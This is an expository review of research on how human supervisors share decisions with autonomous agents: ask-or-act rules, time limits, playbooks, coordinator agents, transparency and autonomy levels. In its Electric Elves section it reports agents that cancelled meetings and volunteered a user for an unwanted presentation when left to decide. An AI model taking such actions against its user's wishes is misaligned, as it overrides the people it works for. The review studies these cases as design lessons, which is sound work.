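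An agent can also wait before it asks. The LookOut researchers recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the calendar. Users spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers according to the length of the message. A drone could save a minor question until the supervisor next turns to it, when the question would disrupt her work very little.

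Horvitz explains the logic of the rule and the design of LookOut, but doesn't report a trial of whether people got more done with LookOut. The logic is sound if the values are right, but those values are a matter of judgement. In the example, changing the value of asking by 0.2 was enough to stop the agent from asking.

### What to do if nobody answers

The rule assigns a fixed value to asking, as if a reply were certain. When the user didn't reply, LookOut withdrew after a while. This is fine when the only loss is a calendar entry, but a poor solution when other people or agents are waiting for the decision.

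*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a system the researchers used in their own research group at the University of Southern California. It gave each member a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. The first version learned from each user's answers which decisions to make itself and which to hand over to the user. Once it had handed over a decision, it waited indefinitely for a reply, even when colleagues had already arrived for a meeting and were sitting there waiting.

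The researchers then added a time limit: if the user did not respond within five minutes, Friday decided. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, for a total of about four hours. One Friday also cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had drawn too general a rule from a few examples, rather than because of the time limit.

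Their solution was to have the agent plan a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a sequence of steps that sets in advance whom to ask, how long to wait and what to do next. In an H step, the agent hands the decision to the human user, and in an A step it decides itself. H(5)A means that the user has five minutes, after which the agent decides. In a D step, the agent changes the arrangements with the rest of the team to allow more time for the decision, for example by delaying a meeting. In the strategy ADH, the agent first tries to decide. If it cannot, it arranges for more time and then asks the user.

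The version of Friday that cancelled the research meeting was in effect following H(5)A for every decision it handed over. What the new approach adds is a way to choose a different strategy for each decision. The agent compares strategies by four things: how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely each is to respond by a given time, what the delay costs the team, and what it costs to buy time. If the quality of the decisions does not change over time, the expected utility of asking the human for a time *T* and then letting the agent decide is

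EU = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)] ∫_T^∞ *P*(*t*) d*t*.

*Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, *W*(*t*) is the loss from waiting until time *t*, and *P*(*t*) describes how likely the human is to respond at each moment. The first term covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers cases where no reply does, so the team gets the agent's decision and also takes the loss from waiting.

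Suppose there is a 70% chance that the supervisor answers a drone after one minute, and a 30% chance that she never notices the request. Her decision is worth 1 and the drone's own decision 0.6. Each minute of waiting costs 0.1. After ten minutes the chance has gone, and no decision is worth anything. Four strategies then compare as follows:

- The drone decides at once (A): 0.6.
- The drone asks and waits indefinitely (H): 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (0 − 1) = 0.33.
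- The drone asks and waits up to five minutes (H(5)A): 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.66.
- The drone asks and waits up to one minute (H(1)A): 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.78.

Asking can be the best or the worst choice here, depending on what the drone does if the supervisor doesn't reply. The supervisor's workload also affects the chance of a reply. If that chance falls below 25%, even the one-minute strategy is worth less than deciding at once.

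The drone might do better still with a D step, such as having its neighbour cover the rest of its strip while it waits. The agent has to plan these steps together, because steps that look reasonable one at a time can add up to a bad plan. Each of the 50 five-minute delays was a small nuisance, but a single long delay would have been better than all of them.

In experiments on their planning method, Scerri and colleagues found that an agent may act more independently when changing the team's arrangements causes very little or very great disruption than when the disruption is moderate. A plausible reason is that when delays are very disruptive, the agent can't use them to give the user more time to answer, and when they cause little disruption, it can put off the decision until it can make it alone.

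The revised Fridays ran around the clock for months and made many thousands of decisions about when to hand over control. Scerri and colleagues judged these decisions consistently sensible. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because they were evaluating their own system in their own research group. Some users still wanted firmer guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or require Friday to ask.

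Scerri and colleagues call all this "adjustable autonomy", although the agent itself decides when to hand over control. The agent often cannot tell whether the handover has worked. If it asks by email, it may be unable to check whether the user has read the message or knows that the decision is hers. Jiang and Arkin treat handovers as a weak point of any team, and mention a man in Florida who lost the wrong leg after two hospital teams miscommunicated during his handover. A time limit can also run out while the supervisor is considering the question. A drone following H(1)A will already have decided if the supervisor opens its question after 50 seconds and answers 20 seconds later. The display should therefore show who holds each decision and for how much longer.

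### How often to prompt a supervisor

Planning software can repeatedly ask a supervisor whether they want a new plan throughout a mission. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested how often it should ask. One person supervised a simulated network of different kinds of unmanned vehicles. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves and planned their own routes, while the supervisor approved the overall plan.

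In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), the software could produce a new plan within seconds, so the researchers limited its prompts to one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. When the software had a schedule that it rated better than the current one, a button turned green and an alert sounded. The supervisor could compare the two plans, then accept the new one, reject it or try to modify it. She could also ignore the prompt, or request a new plan without being prompted.

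The researchers measured workload as the percentage of time that the supervisor was busy. More frequent prompts raised workload and lowered both the supervisor's and the system's performance. The increase in workload is unsurprising. If comparing two plans takes 10 seconds (an invented figure), a supervisor who responds to every prompt spends a third of her time comparing plans when prompts arrive every 30 seconds, 22% when they arrive every 45 seconds and 8% when they arrive every 120 seconds. She also has to identify targets, create search tasks, answer messages and approve every weapon launch.

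Supervisors who followed the software's prompts, whom the researchers called "Consenters", performed better and had lower workloads. Those who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own increased their workload and got worse performance from the vehicles. These results don't establish that people should simply follow the software's suggestions, because the researchers varied the prompts but let participants choose whether to follow them. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the software, so greater skill may explain both their cooperation and their results.

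Some participants also had reasons for ignoring the prompt. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) reports that about 35% found the planner frustrating, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". A prompt indicates only that a plan is better by the software's measure, so the supervisor still has to judge whether it fits her own priorities.

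In a follow-up experiment, Clare and colleagues let people change how often they were prompted. Twenty-nine participants each completed three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Participants could turn a dial to choose any interval from 1 to 360 seconds, or to switch the prompts off. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions.

The starting value strongly influenced their choices. Participants who started at 30 seconds had an average interval of 65 seconds over the mission, compared with 102 seconds for those who started at 120. In 12 of the 29 missions that started at 30 seconds, the participant never touched the dial. These missions also had the worst results for finding and tracking targets. Participants destroyed the most hostile targets when they started at 45 seconds.

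Yet on average people opened the comparison of plans about equally often, whatever the starting interval, so extra replanning cannot easily explain the poor results at 30 seconds. The alerts themselves may have worsened performance by repeatedly drawing attention away from the map. If so, questions impair a supervisor's performance even when she ignores them.

Workload did not differ significantly between the three starting intervals, and Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let people moderate their own load. This is plausible, but they compared the result with the earlier experiment, not with a group working without the dial at the same time, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the workloads were equal. The dial also did not improve overall performance. A sensible default interval probably matters at least as much as being able to change it.

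No single replanning rate is best for every mission. Maere and Clare (2010), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking. A timer is a crude trigger whatever its rate. By Horvitz's reasoning, the software should prompt the operator only when the expected improvement is worth the interruption. For example, it should not take up ten seconds of the operator's attention, which all the vehicles share, to save one vehicle ten seconds of flying.

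### Where the probability comes from

Everything so far assumes that the agent has a reasonable estimate of *p*. Estimating *p* was easy for LookOut because it had to answer only one narrow question about each email, and the researchers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. It could then keep learning by checking its estimates against whether users opened the calendar.

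An agent can also estimate how its user will react if it steps in. Natarajan (2025), in *Adaptive Agents for Mixed-Initiative Human-AI Collaborations*, tested this with a navigation task in which neither the person nor the agent could see everything. The person steered, but the agent could stop or take control to find a safer or shorter path, and the person could accept or oppose this. In a study with 30 people, the interventions improved team performance, especially when the agent took control, although people differed in which kind they preferred. A second study, with 28 new participants, tested an agent that continually updated its estimate of how much the person relied on it and used this to decide when and how to intervene. Teams performed better with this agent than with the simpler ones, and people trusted it more. In both studies, the person could give one agent their full attention,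 which someone supervising a group of four drones cannot do.

Natarajan also reports earlier studies with 195 people in which delaying an agent's suggestions made users less likely to rely on them too much. So an agent that waits before making a suggestion may annoy the person less and also get a better answer, presumably because the person has had time to form their own view.

The estimate is harder to obtain for a coding agent built on a language model. Its tasks are more varied than LookOut's, and a developer who asks for a dark theme may never have shown whether she also wants the agent to reorganise the shared style files. The agent can state a probability, or the system can run the same request several times and count how often the agent makes the same choice. But either number may reflect how likely the change is to work rather than how likely the developer is to want it.

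Errors in the stated probability reduce expected utility by an amount that is easy to calculate from the first table. Suppose an agent states a 90% probability that the developer wants an action, but the true figure is 70%. It acts, for an expected utility of 0.73, when asking would have been worth 0.8. An agent that states 50% when the true figure is 95% asks, for 0.8, when acting would have been worth about 0.96, and it interrupts the developer unnecessarily.

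An agent's probability estimates need to distinguish between cases as well as be right on average. Suppose developers want the action 95% of the time in half of all cases and 45% of the time in the other half. An agent that always states 70% is correct overall, but it will ask every time and score 0.8. If it could tell the two kinds of case apart, it would act in the first and ask in the second, which would raise its average score to about 0.88 with half as many questions. Before relying on the rule, a designer should use a record of past decisions to check whether developers wanted the action in about 70% of the cases where the agent stated 70%, and whether the agent's estimates vary enough to separate the easy cases from the doubtful ones.

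Even with a good estimate, an agent still needs a way to handle unanswered questions. In the interviews by Long and colleagues, coding sessions got stuck when developers missed their questions. Those sessions were following strategy H with no time limit, just like the first version of Friday. A limit would let them continue, but they could end up working from a bad guess. A coding agent can often do better by leaving the question open and working on another part of the task, or by trying out its guess on a separate copy of the code that the developer can throw away.

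A wrong guess does less harm when the agent works on a disposable copy. If an unwanted action is worth 0.7 instead of 0.1, the expected utility of acting becomes 0.7 + 0.3*p*. Acting is then better than both waiting and asking whenever *p* is above a third, even when the developer has plenty of time for questions. This seems a much better reason to drop a question than the developer being too busy to answer it. The figure of 0.7 assumes that she can quickly recognise an unwanted version. If she has to read several hundred lines to find out that she doesn't want them, answering a question would have taken less of her time.

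## How supervisor and agents divide the plan

Rules for acting, asking and waiting cover one decision at a time. In a longer mission, someone also has to make the overall plan and repair it when something goes wrong. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide this work between the supervisor and the agents, which differ mainly in who breaks the goal into steps and what the supervisor has to do when a step fails.

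The four-drone search of the flooded valley is a useful test of ways to divide the plan. Suppose the supervisor knows that many villagers meant to shelter in a school on the northern slope, and the school is missing from the drones' data. Twenty minutes into the search, the third drone runs low on battery and has to fly home, leaving a third of its strip unsearched. Any division of the plan has to get the school searched early and the rest of the strip searched eventually.

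### Managing robots one by one or as a team

In the simplest arrangement, the supervisor plans for each drone in turn, drawing a route for the first and leaving it to fly before moving on to the second. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) contrasts this sequential style with a playbook style, in which a person gives a group of robots one high-level instruction and the robots coordinate the details.

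In one of four experiments, 23 people guided three simulated robots to goals on a map. Whenever a robot reached a goal, another goal appeared elsewhere. Some robots needed direct steering, while others could find their own way to a chosen area. The researchers had measured how well each kind of robot performed with more or less attention, and they used those measurements to predict how long the teams would take if people attended to the robots in turn.

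In the most complex world, teams with two or three steered robots did better than predicted. The robots needed help too often for people to take them in turn, so people in effect invented a plan for the whole team. They spread the robots across the map in a "zone defense", sent whichever robot was close to a goal, and ignored goals that were far from every robot. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that a system should let people switch between individual plans and a team plan as their workload changes.

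### Calling a play

In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed the playbook idea into a general account of delegation. A play, as in American football, is a named, rehearsed plan. The supervisor calls it, sets some constraints, and leaves the remaining steps to the automation.

The supervisor might call "search area", outline the valley on a map, and add that the school comes first and that one drone must stay within reach of the boat. The software then divides the valley into strips, assigns the drones and calculates their routes. She checks the result and starts the mission.

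A play is organized as a tree of choices. The drones can search an area in parallel strips or in a spiral around a point. If they use strips, the supervisor or the automation has to set the boundaries, assign each strip and choose the flying height. The supervisor can make only the top-level choice, or she can also settle a detail further down, such as which drone searches around the school. *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007) describes a design for controlling army robots that gives the operator this choice. The operator picks a mission template, such as reconnaissance, and has to specify certain parameters. Either the operator or the automation can fill in the others.

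When the third drone turns back, the neighbouring drones divide its unsearched area between them without involving the supervisor, provided the play's designers foresaw this. Otherwise, she has to notice the gap and call another play to fill it, perhaps when she has no attention to spare.

Freedy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a robot version of "capture the flag" as partial support for delegation. They also warn that delegation interfaces could increase workload or slow down task switching. They propose a design but don't test it. Two more experiments by Goodrich and colleagues give better guidance on what a play should look like.

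In the first, 11 people used three robots to catch three moving opponents. A catch required two robots close to the same opponent. Games of Tetris occasionally interrupted the participants, who could not see or direct their robots during these games. One version had a team command that sent all three robots to a chosen point, where they stopped. Very few people used it, but more did when the robots resumed searching by themselves after the move. Compared with a version without the team command, the robots that resumed searching found opponents less often while people were attending to them, but much more often during the interruptions. A play for the valley should therefore include what a drone does when it finishes its strip, since a drone that just hovers needs her attention again.

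In the second, 30 people planned missions in which three robots had to cross dangerous terrain and reach different places at the same time or in a set order. One display let people choose and alter the robots' paths on a map. The other three displays left out the paths and showed possible arrival times, the risk to each robot, or a graph of risk against arrival time. Whenever a person made a change for one robot, the software adjusted the others to keep the timing right.

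With the map, people reported a significantly higher workload on the NASA-TLX and needed more mouse clicks, yet their plans exposed the robots to more risk. The map was quicker than the other displays only when parts of the terrain were off limits. So a supervisor should probably set limits on time and risk and leave the routes to the software, unless she knows something about the terrain that the software doesn't take into account, such as the school in the valley.

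### Putting one agent in charge of the others

Another way to reduce the supervisor's work is to put a coordinator agent between her and the drones. RoboLeader, which Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes developed at the US Army Research Laboratory, is the best-known example. A person supervises RoboLeader, which monitors a group of vehicles and suggests changes when something unexpected happens.

When the third drone runs low on battery, a coordinator works out that the second drone can finish the strip and sends the supervisor a single proposal. She accepts it, rejects it or asks for another. With a playbook, she would have to start the change herself if the play did not cover it.

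The saving depends on how much easier it is to check a solution than to find one. The drones in the fan-out example each needed 3 minutes of help after 9 minutes alone, so four of them took up all of the supervisor's time. If a coordinator drafts an answer to every problem and the supervisor needs one minute to check each, she is busy for 4 minutes in every 12, or a third of the time. If she finds that one of the four answers is wrong and has to solve that problem herself, the total rises to 7 minutes, or 58%. If she misses the error, she is still busy for only a third of the time, but the drones fly a bad plan.

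In *Humans and Autonomy*, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) review RoboLeader simulations covering surveillance, policing and convoys. In the convoy studies, participants supervised a drone, a robotic ground vehicle and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats all around their own vehicle. RoboLeader suggested route changes. Short written explanations made people less likely to follow its bad suggestions, but superfluous information worsened their performance. Results also varied with people's gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in controlling their attention, so Barnes and colleagues recommend adapting training and decision support to the individual.

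They describe these effects but don't report their sizes. The RoboLeader work is therefore more useful as advice on explanations than as proof that a coordinator lets one person supervise many more vehicles.

A coordinator can itself supervise other coordinators, each with its own group of drones. Barnes and colleagues see this as a way to keep the number of decisions manageable while leaving the human at the top, and the network can reorganise itself if one agent fails. But a mistake by a coordinator affects every drone below it. If its map omits a power line, all four routes may fail to account for it. The coordinator is also unlikely to ask about a school missing from its data, so the supervisor still has to think of mentioning it.

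### Planning together

In mixed-initiative planning, the supervisor and the software work on the same plan, and either can propose or repair a step. A planning assistant for German military helicopters was designed to work this way. The pilot plans the helicopter's route and the tasks of several drones that scout ahead, while the assistant monitors the pilot's actions and occasionally intervenes.

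The assistant has three reasons to step in: the pilot has stopped planning but more is needed, the plan breaks a constraint, or the plan could be much better. The third reason applies only when the situation is calm and the pilot has time. Otherwise an adequate plan is enough. The designers took this idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people usually stop looking once a solution is good enough. The assistant also tries to step in as late and as little as possible, making one small suggestion at a time.

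In the valley, the supervisor would sketch the search herself, beginning with the school. The software might calculate that the third drone's strip is too long for its battery. It would first wait in case she was about to correct this. If she moved on to something else, it would suggest giving part of the strip to the second drone. The problem that interrupted the mission under the other arrangements would not arise, provided the battery behaved as predicted. She would also know the plan well because she had made most of it, but she would have to do more of the planning than with a playbook.

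In one test, 21 German military cadets assigned a single drone to three targets, either by hand or by accepting or declining the assistant's proposal. The researchers deliberately made one proposal per cadet wrong, after warning the cadets that this could happen. With proposals, the average time fell from 15.3 to 10.1 seconds. The average NASA-TLX score fell from 32.1 to 23.1, but the *p*-value was 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. (The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the proposals had no effect.) A plan for one drone and three targets is easy to check. A plan for four drones over a whole valley could take longer to check properly, and people might be more tempted to accept it unread.

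Ten people then flew a simulated helicopter while replanning the mission five times per flight. They replanned on a map display, with simple spoken commands, or by talking to the assistant. Compared with the map, performance on a side task improved by 25% with spoken commands and 40% with the assistant, while altitude varied about 41% less with spoken commands and 42% less with the assistant. Most of the benefit seems to have come from keeping their hands free, since the assistant improved on spoken commands in the side task but made almost no further difference to the flying. Neither test examined the rules for when to step in, which are the most distinctive part of the design.

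### Roles that follow from dependence

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object that most work on human-agent teams is about how independent the agent should be and who should control which task. They would start from interdependence, the ways one party's actions depend on another's. An agent must be aware of these dependencies, account for them in its decisions, and be able to support them.

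Their approach is a method for designing an arrangement, not an alternative to the playbook or the coordinator. The designer lists who depends on whom, and for what. Some dependencies are *hard*: the second drone cannot take over the unsearched area unless it learns where the third drone stopped. Others are *soft*, because the work can continue if they are not met but would go better if they were. The drones can search the valley without knowing about the school, but would search it in a different order if they knew.

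Each dependency also creates a need for monitoring. If the supervisor depends on the third drone, either she watches its battery level, which the drone must display, or the drone alerts her in time. Drones must also be able to act on what she tells them. Telling a drone about the school doesn't help if its planning software can't accept a priority in mid-flight. A drone that lacks these abilities could search entirely by itself and still be a poor member of the team.

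Johnson and colleagues tested the idea with 12 people in teams of two to eight, without any agents. The players moved coloured blocks from nine rooms to a drop-off point in a given colour order. Each player could see only the room they were in, but they could talk freely. Typically, about 60% of what they said was updates on their progress or on where blocks were. These updates were mostly optional, since a team could finish the task without them. As the colour order became more complex, progress updates made up a larger share of what players said.

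The pilot study gives good evidence that people in a team want more information than the task requires, but it does not establish that a supervisor would benefit from receiving extra information from her drones. If each of four drones sent her an update every 30 seconds, she would receive eight messages a minute, and most would not require a decision.

### What agents must disclose

A supervisor can share a plan with agents only if she can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Chen, Barnes and others therefore developed the *situation-awareness-based agent transparency* model, usually shortened to SAT. It adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the question of what an agent should disclose. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes the third level as including the chance of failure and any uncertainty in the prediction. For the unfinished strip in the valley,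 the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the agent discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, state and intended action | The second drone will finish the third drone's strip |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | It is closest, and the fourth drone must stay near the boat |
| 3 | The expected outcome and its uncertainty | It should finish in 14 minutes, with a 20% chance that wind forces it back first |

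The first level is enough for the supervisor to follow what happens. The second lets her object that the boat has moved and the fourth drone is free. The third lets her decide whether a one-in-five chance of another gap is acceptable.

Barnes and colleagues summarise several experiments with the model. In one, by Mercado and others, people defended a simulated base with unmanned vehicles. A planning agent offered two plans and recommended plan A. Each person worked through 24 scenarios, eight with only the first level of information, eight with the first two, and eight with all three. Incoming alerts supported plan A in 63% of the scenarios and plan B in the rest, so anyone who always accepted the recommendation would have been wrong 37% of the time.

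*Misuse* means following a recommendation that is wrong, and *disuse* means rejecting one that is right. Both errors became less frequent with the second and third levels. Trust was higher when people saw all three levels, and neither workload nor response time got worse. The drop in both errors is a strong result because a display that only made people more trusting would have reduced disuse but increased misuse.

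The third level in that experiment included uncertainty, so it was not clear whether the uncertainty or the level's other information had helped. Stowers and others separated the two in a follow-up study. Adding uncertainty improved performance, most clearly in helping people reject wrong recommendations, but it did not significantly increase trust. However, two studies with a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad found no advantage in showing uncertainty. In one, showing the robot's reasoning increased trust. In the other, showing its predictions improved trust and situation awareness.

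Barnes and colleagues leave open why the results differ. One possible reason is that people in the planning task chose between two complete plans, where it helps to know how likely each is to fail, whereas a robot that has to react at once offers less to choose from. If so, the display should show uncertainty for the proposal the supervisor is deciding on, and can omit it from the overview of what every drone is doing.

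Trust alone is a poor measure of whether a disclosure helps. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) compared four transparency modes for people working with several robots. Participants' trust in the interface differed significantly between modes (*p* = 0.005), but the points they earned did not (*p* = 0.206).

More agents also give the supervisor more to read. With three levels of information for each of four drones, she has 12 sets to keep up with. In *Demand-Driven Transparency For Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, Vered, Howe and colleagues (2018) compared letting people choose which parts of an agent's reasoning to look at with making them go through it in a fixed order. When people could choose, their performance was the same, their workload was lower and their trust was higher. Choosing suits a supervisor who is short of time, although she may not think to open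 the reasoning behind a proposal that looks plausible but is wrong.

### Editing a plan with software agents

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, combines several of these arrangements for agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) call its two main ways of sharing work *co-planning* and *co-tasking*.

A coordinator called the Orchestrator first asks the user about anything unclear in the request. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, each assigned to an agent. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes, and nothing starts until she accepts the plan. The Orchestrator then repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete, whether the plan still works and which agent should act next. It drafts a new plan for her approval if the current one has failed.

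The user can pause the work at any time or take over the agent's browser. For example, an employee booking a shuttle to work might correct the pick-up point in the plan, let the agent find the booking page, choose a different seat herself and then hand back control. The Orchestrator also treats the user as a member of its team and can assign steps to her, such as proving to a website that she is human. A separate safeguard prompts her for approval before actions that may be irreversible.

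A short written description of the user determines when the Orchestrator asks her for input. Under this description, she can clarify the task or help when the agents are stuck, but the agents should do their best first. The designers chose the wording by trying out the system, since they had no data on when to interrupt her. This approach is much simpler than Horvitz's comparison of expected utilities, but much harder to check.

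Mozannar and colleagues measured the value of human help by having a second language model play the user on 162 research questions. The system completed 30.3% of them alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question, although it asked that user for help in only 10% of tasks. But the simulated user also gave the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the system had none, so part of the gain may have come from the user doing the work. A simulated user also replies at once and has no other sessions to look after. The agents ran on models from 2024, so the completion rates are now mostly of historical interest.

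The researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. Each person ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. *Magentic-UI* reports that the system scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five of the 12 participants wanted to use it frequently. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a study with the same set-up, whose 12 participants all worked for a large technology firm and already knew agentic systems. Less experienced users might well find it harder to divide the work with agents.

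Participants often edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add a personal preference. They were less happy with later changes, because the system sometimes ignored these. Some also found it excessive to request a change and then approve the plan that contained it. Several wanted the system to ask more questions at the start when a task was vague, and two preferred to get the questions together instead of one at a time. For someone running three tasks, one interruption with four questions is probably easier to handle than four interruptions.

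Participants could correct the agent but did not always do so. One noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to "just trust it". Another accepted five recipes although the agent should have found six. These choices are reasonable for low-stakes tasks such as listing appetisers. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot establish how often sharing the work led to a better result.

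### Agents that start the discussion

In Magentic-UI, the user sets the topic and the agents help with it. *DocuTeam* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents can also raise their own topics. The system runs inside the document editor Notion, and each agent represents a different point of view, such as that of a manager worried about the budget or an event planner who wants excitement.

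When the user edits a passage and then stops typing for two seconds, at least three agents each rate from 0 to 1 how much the passage needs new ideas, a discussion or an evaluation. If the average rating for any of these three needs exceeds 0.75, as it does with ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the agents start talking. The rule does not account for how busy the user is. A background agent chooses who speaks next, asks the user about her preferences if necessary, and ends the discussion when it has reached its goal. The user can join in, add or remove agents, or drag a useful remark into her text.

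Twenty people each improved two event plans, spending 30 minutes on one with DocuTeam and 30 on the other with a version in which only the user could start a discussion, from a separate panel. Two experienced event planners rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had produced them:

| Quality | DocuTeam | User-started version | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.20 | 2.68 | 0.047 |
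| Relevance | 3.30 | 2.78 | 0.048 |
| Specificity | 3.25 | 2.28 | 0.001 |
| Workability | 3.40 | 3.28 | 0.623 |

The gain in specificity is convincing. The gains in novelty and relevance are barely statistically significant, and with four comparisons, one or two such results could be due to chance. It is also unclear how much the agents' initiative contributed, because DocuTeam, unlike the other version, attached each discussion to a passage in the document, and participants gave this as a reason the advice was specific.

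People sent 2.7 messages to steer the discussions with DocuTeam and 5.0 without it. Yet their average workload rating was slightly higher with DocuTeam, at 4.65 compared with 4.26 on a seven-point scale, though the difference was not significant. In interviews, participants said they spent less effort directing the agents and more keeping up with the agents' messages, which some found overwhelming at first.

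People were also no more confident in their plans, even though the plans were better, because the agents' objections and alternatives made them doubt their own work. That doubt is reasonable to accept for a better plan when someone has one document and half an hour. But a person supervising several such teams would have to read objections from all of them, which could quickly fill her time.

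## Who may change an agent's level of autonomy

An agent may need more or less autonomy during a mission than the initial plan gave it. The system can make that change by itself (adaptive autonomy), the supervisor can make it (adjustable autonomy), or either can (mixed initiative). In theory, mixed initiative should work better than the other two, because agents need not wait for a busy supervisor and she can still overrule them. But it also lets the supervisor and the system undo each other's changes. Few experiments have compared the three arrangements directly, and their results conflict on which is best.

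### One supervisor and 200 searchers

Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, compared all three in a simulated wilderness search. Participants had ten minutes per trial to find five missing people with 200 robotic searchers. Ten items from each missing person's backpack lay around that person, among hundreds of irrelevant objects spread across the map. The searchers' finds went into a queue, and the participant pressed "keep" or "reject" for each one.

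The searchers could work in three ways. In a coarse sweep, they moved 30 metres apart and chose their own areas. In a fine search, they moved 6 metres apart and combed a small area around a backpack item until the participant confirmed that they had found its owner. In the third, they swept an area the participant had assigned and then waited for instructions.

Under adaptive autonomy, the participant only classified items. When she kept a backpack item, some searchers began a fine search around it without further orders. They went back to coarse sweeps once she confirmed the missing person.

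Under adjustable autonomy, the operator used a menu to decide whether searchers chose their own areas or waited for her to choose them. A fine search began only if she drew a small area around an item and assigned searchers to it.

With mixed initiative, the searchers initially chose their own areas. The participant could send them somewhere else, and they went back to choosing for themselves when they finished there. A fine search could begin either way.

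In the first study, 12 participants each completed four trials, with 200 or 400 irrelevant objects on the map. The three arrangements did not differ significantly in the number of people found. They differed only in the distance the searchers travelled, the ground they covered and the number of items classified, all of which Hardin and Goodrich had rated as unimportant.

For the second study, with 18 people, they slowed the searchers down and halved their chance of noticing an object, from 50% to 25% in a coarse sweep and from 90% to 45% in a fine search. Some participants also got a map with the likely areas shaded, though one of the five shaded areas was wrong. The shading made little difference to most measures, perhaps because participants often sent searchers a long way across the map when others were nearer. The arrangement mattered much more:

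| Measure | Adaptive | Adjustable | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people found | Fewest | Tied for most | Tied for most |
| Calculated probability of success | Lowest | Second | About 57% |
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Below 55% | 63% |
| Time searchers stood idle | None | 18% | None |
| Average time steps to classify an item | 163 | 923 | 550 |

An idle rate of 18% means that an average of 36 of the 200 searchers were doing nothing. Some participants were too busy to give new orders, some did not notice that a sweep had ended, and some had trouble finding the idle searchers on the screen. Similarly, most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone study occurred because supervisors did not notice that a drone needed them.

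Slow classification also delays the search, because nobody can start a fine search around an item that is still in the queue. Participants with adaptive autonomy classified items quickly because they had no other tasks. Those with adjustable autonomy took more than five times as long per item.

### Did mixed initiative win?

Hardin and Goodrich conclude that mixed initiative was better than both adaptive autonomy and adjustable autonomy. Their results support the first comparison fairly well, but the second only weakly.

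The two arrangements tied on the main task, finding people, but mixed initiative did better on probability of success, the other measure that the researchers rated highly. This is the chance that a missing person is in an area multiplied by the chance that a searcher on a given path would notice that person. The researchers assumed that the first chance peaked at the person's true position and fell to zero 50 cells away. A team can therefore score well by searching close to missing people, even if it finds no one. This is useful because luck affects how many people a team finds in ten minutes, but the result depends on the assumed distribution.

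The overall ranking also depends on the importance given to each measure. Hardin and Goodrich decided this themselves, drawing on the views of search-and-rescue experts. Adaptive autonomy came first in ground covered, items classified and speed of classification, none of which they rated as highly important. They also ranked mixed initiative first for management workload, but left adaptive autonomy out of that comparison because its supervisors had no searchers to manage. Counting this as zero work would have put adaptive autonomy first on that measure.

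A bigger reservation is that the advantage on the main task appeared only after the researchers changed the detection model. The first study used detection rates from search-and-rescue experts and found no such advantage. The second used lower rates, which made a coarse sweep less likely to succeed, so it mattered more where people sent the searchers. Hardin and Goodrich say that this was the purpose and that the new rates are harder to defend as realistic. The second study is good evidence that human direction helps agents that search badly on their own. With better agents, the advantage might be smaller or absent, as it was in the first study.

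Even the evidence for faster classification is weaker than it looks in the table. In the first study, with 200 irrelevant objects, items took 511 time steps under mixed initiative and 926 under adjustable autonomy. With 400 objects, they took 2,059 and 1,726, so mixed initiative was slower under the heavier load, when a supervisor most needs help. The reversal may be chance, since the study had only 12 participants and found no significant interaction between workload and arrangement.

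It is also unclear how much the results depended on the level of autonomy itself. Participants with adaptive autonomy could not send a searcher anywhere, even if they had a good idea where to look. They may have done poorly only because they had no way to pass on what they knew, such as the location of the school in the flooded valley. The idle time under adjustable autonomy came from the rule that a searcher stops when it finishes an assigned area. A standing order to carry on afterwards should remove most of that idle time, and the supervisor alone would still decide how much freedom the searchers have.

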